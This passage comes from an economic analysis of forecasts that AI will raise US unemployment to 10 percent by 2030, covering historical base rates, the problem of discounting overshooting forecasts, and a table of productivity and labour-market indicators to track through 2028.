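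Unemployment could also reach 10 percent without any of the links. It has done so three times since monthly records began in 1948 (in 1982, 2009 and 2020), and machines caused none of those episodes. As a rough estimate from that record, any period of three and a half years has about a one in eight chance of including such an episode. A forecast of 10 percent unemployment alone could therefore come true for reasons unrelated to AI.

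### Why not just divide by three?

Dividing every AI forecast by about three would be a mistake, even though the robot forecasts for 1990 were 1.4 to 4.1 times too high.

The six robot forecasts were not independent, so they amount to little more than one case. Other forecasts were too low, and dividing them by three would have made them worse. McKinsey's estimate of American mobile phone subscribers was too low by a factor of more than 100, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI test scores.

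The size of an overshoot also depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. If a forecaster expects growth of 35 percent a year and actual growth is 23 percent, the forecast is 1.3 times the actual figure after three years, 2.1 times after eight and 4 times after fifteen, even though the error in the growth rate is the same throughout.

It isn't even clear how to apply the discount to an unemployment rate. Dividing Amodei's 10 to 20 percent by three gives 3.3 to 6.7 percent, and the low end would be a fall from the 4 percent baseline used here. Dividing the rise from that baseline by three instead gives a rate of 6 to 9.3 percent. The history of robots gives no reason to prefer either method. Hunt and Hunt's comparison with computers and machine tools is a better model.

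### What to watch until the end of 2028

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The thresholds below are judgement calls for testing the claim that AI will cause 10 percent unemployment by May 2030. Readers who prefer different thresholds can write them down now.

| Measure | Latest | Should raise confidence | Should lower confidence |
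|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour over a year | 2.4% | 3.5% or more through 2028 | 2.2% or less |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 7% or more by late 2028, with fast productivity growth | Below 5% in late 2028 |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.3% | Falls more than a point a year | Falls only slowly, as the population ages |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 19% | Passes 30% and spreads to older workers | Stops widening |
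| Office and administrative jobs | BLS expects a fall of about 0.4% a year | Fall 3% or more a year | Stay close to the projection |

Productivity and unemployment have to be read together. High unemployment with ordinary productivity growth points to a slump, while fast productivity growth with low unemployment means demand is keeping up. A sharp cut in AI investment could cause a recession, putting people out of work without a machine replacing any of them. Econbrowser describes that investment as a big contributor to growth, partly offset because firms import much of the equipment.

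Low unemployment during 2027 would be weak evidence against a forecast of 10 percent unemployment by May 2030, because the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues hardly diverge before 2028. Low unemployment in late 2028 would be stronger evidence. A steady climb to 10 percent would put the rate at about 7.4 percent in November 2028. If it were still 5 percent then, it would have to double in eighteen months, faster than it did after 2007.

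The share of adults with a job also needs careful interpretation. CBO expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall to 61.9 percent by 2036, but it was already 61.8 percent in November 2026. Most of the drop came by January, when BLS also updates its population estimates, so part of it may come from that update. Retirement and lower immigration could explain much of the rest.

BLS now publishes categories that rank occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI, which can be used to compare exposed and unexposed jobs. Fixing the categories in advance stops people from later choosing a grouping that suits their argument. Computer jobs are a particularly useful test because BLS expects them to grow 7.3 percent by 2035, while many people expect AI to shrink them. If they fell for a sustained period while the rest of the labour market held steady, that would be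 stronger evidence of AI's effect than any chief executive's announcement.

A single month's or quarter's figures are weak evidence because later revisions can be large. BLS first reported that employers had added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut the figure to 3,000. It also revised third-quarter growth in output per hour from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. That 1.3-point change is as large as the yearly shortfall in demand that would raise unemployment to 10 percent in five years.
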